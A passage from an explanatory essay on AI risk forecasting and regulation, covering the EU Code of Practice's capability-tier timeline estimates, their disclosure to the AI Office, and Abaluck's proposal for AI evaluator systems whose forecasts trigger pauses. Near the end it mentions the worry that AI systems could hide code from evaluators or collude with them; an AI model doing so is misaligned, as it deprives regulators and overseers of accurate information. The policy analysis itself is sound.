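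Companies could publish a third figure, the risk if every developer used the same safeguards as the company writing the report. This would make it harder for a company to use its rivals' weak safeguards to excuse its own. In the example, a developer with an unsafe model would have to report 2%, even though its marginal risk is zero. A developer with a safe model would report 1%, and could point out that the actual risk is higher because of the other four. Each company would still have to estimate what its rivals' models can do.

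## Capability forecasts that EU rules ask of AI developers

Anthropic's Risk Reports mostly cover models that the company already has. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) may also require developers to estimate when they will have more dangerous models. Independent experts drafted the code to help developers comply with the European Union's AI Act.

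### Who has to make the estimates

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the EU's AI Board accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way. In February 2026 a newsletter article, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, listed 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

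Many of the 29 probably have nothing to forecast, because the safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". Such risk comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely as other companies build on the model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models currently count as posing systemic risk if their training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, as GPT-4's and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* publishes the official text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting, who wrote that they had expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these obligations.

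### What a signatory must estimate

For each systemic risk, a developer defines "tiers", levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the developer then estimates when it can reasonably expect to have a model above the highest tier its current models have reached.

Each developer of a systemic-risk model needs at least four of these estimates, because the Code requires tiers for four risks. The risks are attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

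Developers choose where their own capability tiers begin, so their forecasts of when a model will reach the next tier are hard to compare. Suppose two companies measure hacking ability on the same 100-point test. Each has a model that scores 50 and expects to gain 10 points a year. The first company's next tier starts at 60 and the second's at 90, so the first forecasts reaching its next tier in one year and the second in four. They agree about the technology, but a regulator who saw only the dates would think the second company was much less worried.

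The estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions. A distribution would be more useful to a regulator. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 50% chance within 18 months. If the safeguards for that tier take nine months to build, there is at least a 20% chance that they will be late, which a regulator could not tell from the 18-month median alone. The developer must also describe in general terms what safeguards each tier will require, so the regulator can compare them with the forecast.

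Developers may also draw on surveys and on "aggregate forecasts" made with other companies. Pooling should help with questions that affect the whole industry, such as how quickly training methods will improve. It is less suitable for the date, because the measure concerns when a particular company will have the model. If five companies expect to reach the same tier in 6, 8, 10, 18 and 30 months, their median is 10 months. If the leading company reported that median as its own estimate, it would mislead the regulator by giving a date four months later than it expects. The companies would also need to agree on a common tier and on whether their dates allow for pauses.

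### The missing policy assumption

Signatories must support their estimates with justifications, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". For those who sign, this requirement is firmer than the Paris Agreement's rules, under which countries only "should" explain the assumptions behind their emissions projections. But the measure doesn't specify which safeguards, laws or pauses a developer should assume.

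The omission matters least for safeguards, because tiers are mainly about capabilities and the Code's definition of a "model" includes versions with few or no safeguards. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about viruses therefore shouldn't delay a company's date for reaching a biological tier. But the Code allows tiers to use estimates of risk as well, and a company could forecast a later date for such a tier by assuming better filters, even if its capability forecast stayed the same.

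Laws and pauses can change when a company first has the model. The measure covers what developers "reasonably foresee", which sounds like an unconditional forecast, so a company that expects to pause training in the spring should include the pause in its forecast. But elsewhere the Code says that developers should take into account an extrapolation of current research and development when they identify systemic risks, which is closer to assuming no slowdown. A company could therefore defend reporting either Mara's kind of date or Joel's. A regulator that would rather prepare too early than too late would find the date that assumes no pause more useful, but it needs to know which kind the company reported.

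The Code can itself cause a developer to pause. Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must take measures before proceeding if those risks will foreseeably become unacceptable "soon". A company that forecasts reaching a dangerous tier in three months, with no safeguards ready, comes close to admitting that it should stop, which gives it a reason to forecast a later date. Holden Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic under its old safety policy.

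Rivals' actions can also change the date. The signatories meet regularly in a taskforce with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the July meeting covered "marginal-risk" clauses, which companies might use to justify advancing their models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that the office wants strict evidence and procedures.

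Suppose a company would reach the next tier in eight months if it followed a reckless rival, or in 14 months if it waited for its own safeguards. If the clause is meant to be used only in exceptional cases, 14 months seems the better main estimate. The company should still disclose the eight-month estimate, because the AI Office might have to deal with the model that soon.

The Code already requires something like layered disclosure for present risks. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report that compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have brought out its full capabilities. The report must also describe the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months, how future models might differ, and what safeguards it intends to add. Companies could report their timelines in a similar way with little extra work, giving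 one date that assumes their current plans go ahead and another that allows for the pauses and laws they expect.

### Who sees the estimates

Developers put their estimates in a safety framework and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. Signatories must publish a summary of the framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. That information is likely to include the date on which a company expects its next big advance. A company that wants to publish its estimates can follow a sample framework by METR (2025), which includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers.

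California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the law. A company could describe that process in full without predicting when it will have a more dangerous model, so this part of the law doesn't require a forecast. The EU's Code does require one, though the public may never see it.

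The experts who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office was well placed to check the estimates. If they were right, the secrecy of the estimates matters more. In their 2025 statement, they warned that the office's staff faced constant urgent deadlines, and that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

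The AI Office can now demand answers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It could use that power to find out what each company had assumed about pauses.

The AI Office could also check how earlier estimates turned out. Developers must review their frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and must use their best efforts to gather information for the timelines while the model is in use. They must also log how and why they change the framework. Measure 1.1 doesn't require them to compare old estimates with what happened, but the AI Office will have the old versions. The comparison would be fair only if the developer had recorded the policy assumptions behind its estimates.

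### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Under the Code, companies forecast their own capabilities, and nothing happens automatically when a forecast date passes. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes changing both. He wants a government agency or its contractor to build several forecasting systems from leading AI models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to every frontier laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next one, three, six and 12 months.

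A high enough forecast probability would trigger regulation. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is a pause, which would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. He prefers forecasts to rules based on capabilities a model has already shown, because those rules may take effect only after the dangerous moment has passed.

Today's AI systems probably do not forecast well enough for this. Abaluck finds that the best are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. His comparison is indirect. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so he had to link them to newer AI forecasts through two models whose results overlapped for six rounds.

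Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether a forecaster can predict them well. Abaluck would first test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and smaller security incidents, and would also use superforecasters until AI matches them. This is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator with access to a company's schedule could predict release dates very well and still know little about epidemics.

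### What "R&D continuing" assumes

Abaluck's evaluators would make their forecasts "conditional on current/planned R&D continuing". He needs a condition like this because the regulator's response to a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the risk is 3% if a company carries on and 0.5% if the regulator orders a pause, which it does whenever the forecast is above 1%. No unconditional forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 1% triggers a pause that reduces the risk to 0.5%, and any lower forecast leaves the risk at 3%. In the earlier epidemic example, the modellers could find a forecast that would still be accurate after the response to it, but the sudden trigger here rules that out.

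The condition can be read in two ways, however, and one of them would disable the trigger. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If nobody intervenes, the risk is 2%. Now suppose evaluators expect the regulator to block nine out of ten dangerous models. A released model is then probably safe, and the risk given release is only about 0.24%. With a 1% threshold, the regulator would see no reason to act. But the risk is that low only because the evaluators expected the regulator to act. They should therefore estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, and the question should say so.

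The company's own plans remain a problem, because a credible trigger would change them. Suppose a company plans a training run that the evaluators would rate at 3%. To avoid a pause, it adds safeguards that reduce the forecast to 0.8%. Abaluck says this is the intended response, and he is right that the world is safer. But "planned R&D" now means the safer plan, so the regulator sees 0.8% and never acts. A politician could cite years without a pause as proof that the rule is unnecessary. If parliament repealed it, the company might return to the plan with a 3% risk.

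Companies could also learn to stay just below the threshold. Abaluck suggests that the regulator might combine several dangers by taking the largest probability. If three independent dangers each had a probability of 0.9%, the combined figure would be 0.9%, which is below the threshold. But the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2.7%. Adding the probabilities would be safer for small risks like these.

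Abaluck recognizes that vague questions cause trouble and gives an example of a properly specified one. Evaluators suppose that OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, and they estimate the chance that access to it contributes to an incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. This is clear, but it may not be a forecast of what would happen under current plans. If the risk is 2% without the safeguards and 0.1% with them, and OpenAI is 95% likely to include them, the risk under its plans is about 0.2%. A 1% threshold would trigger a pause if applied to the 2% figure but not the 0.2% figure, so the regulator would have to decide which one the rule uses.

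Companies might instead avoid a pause by hiding information. Abaluck proposes regular audits, with penalties ranging from fines to losing permission to train models, and criminal liability in some cases. He also worries that AI systems could hide code from the evaluators or collude with them, and he doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. If companies or AI systems hid information, a low forecast would partly reflect the evaluators' limited access.

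He accepts that the ideal forecast would show how much each possible regulation changes the risk, but thinks such a forecast would depend too heavily on the regulation's details. His simpler forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which. This is a reasonable place to start, but the evaluators could do a little more without modeling every possible law. Each company could file its plan on a fixed date, and the evaluators could keep forecasting the risk of both that plan and the current one. In the example, the regulator would see 3% for the filed plan and 0.8% for the current one, and could tell that the company had become safer since filing. Companies might file alarming plans to take credit for improving them later, much as a government can raise its emissions baseline. To check for this, the evaluators could compare each filed plan with the company's code and training runs.
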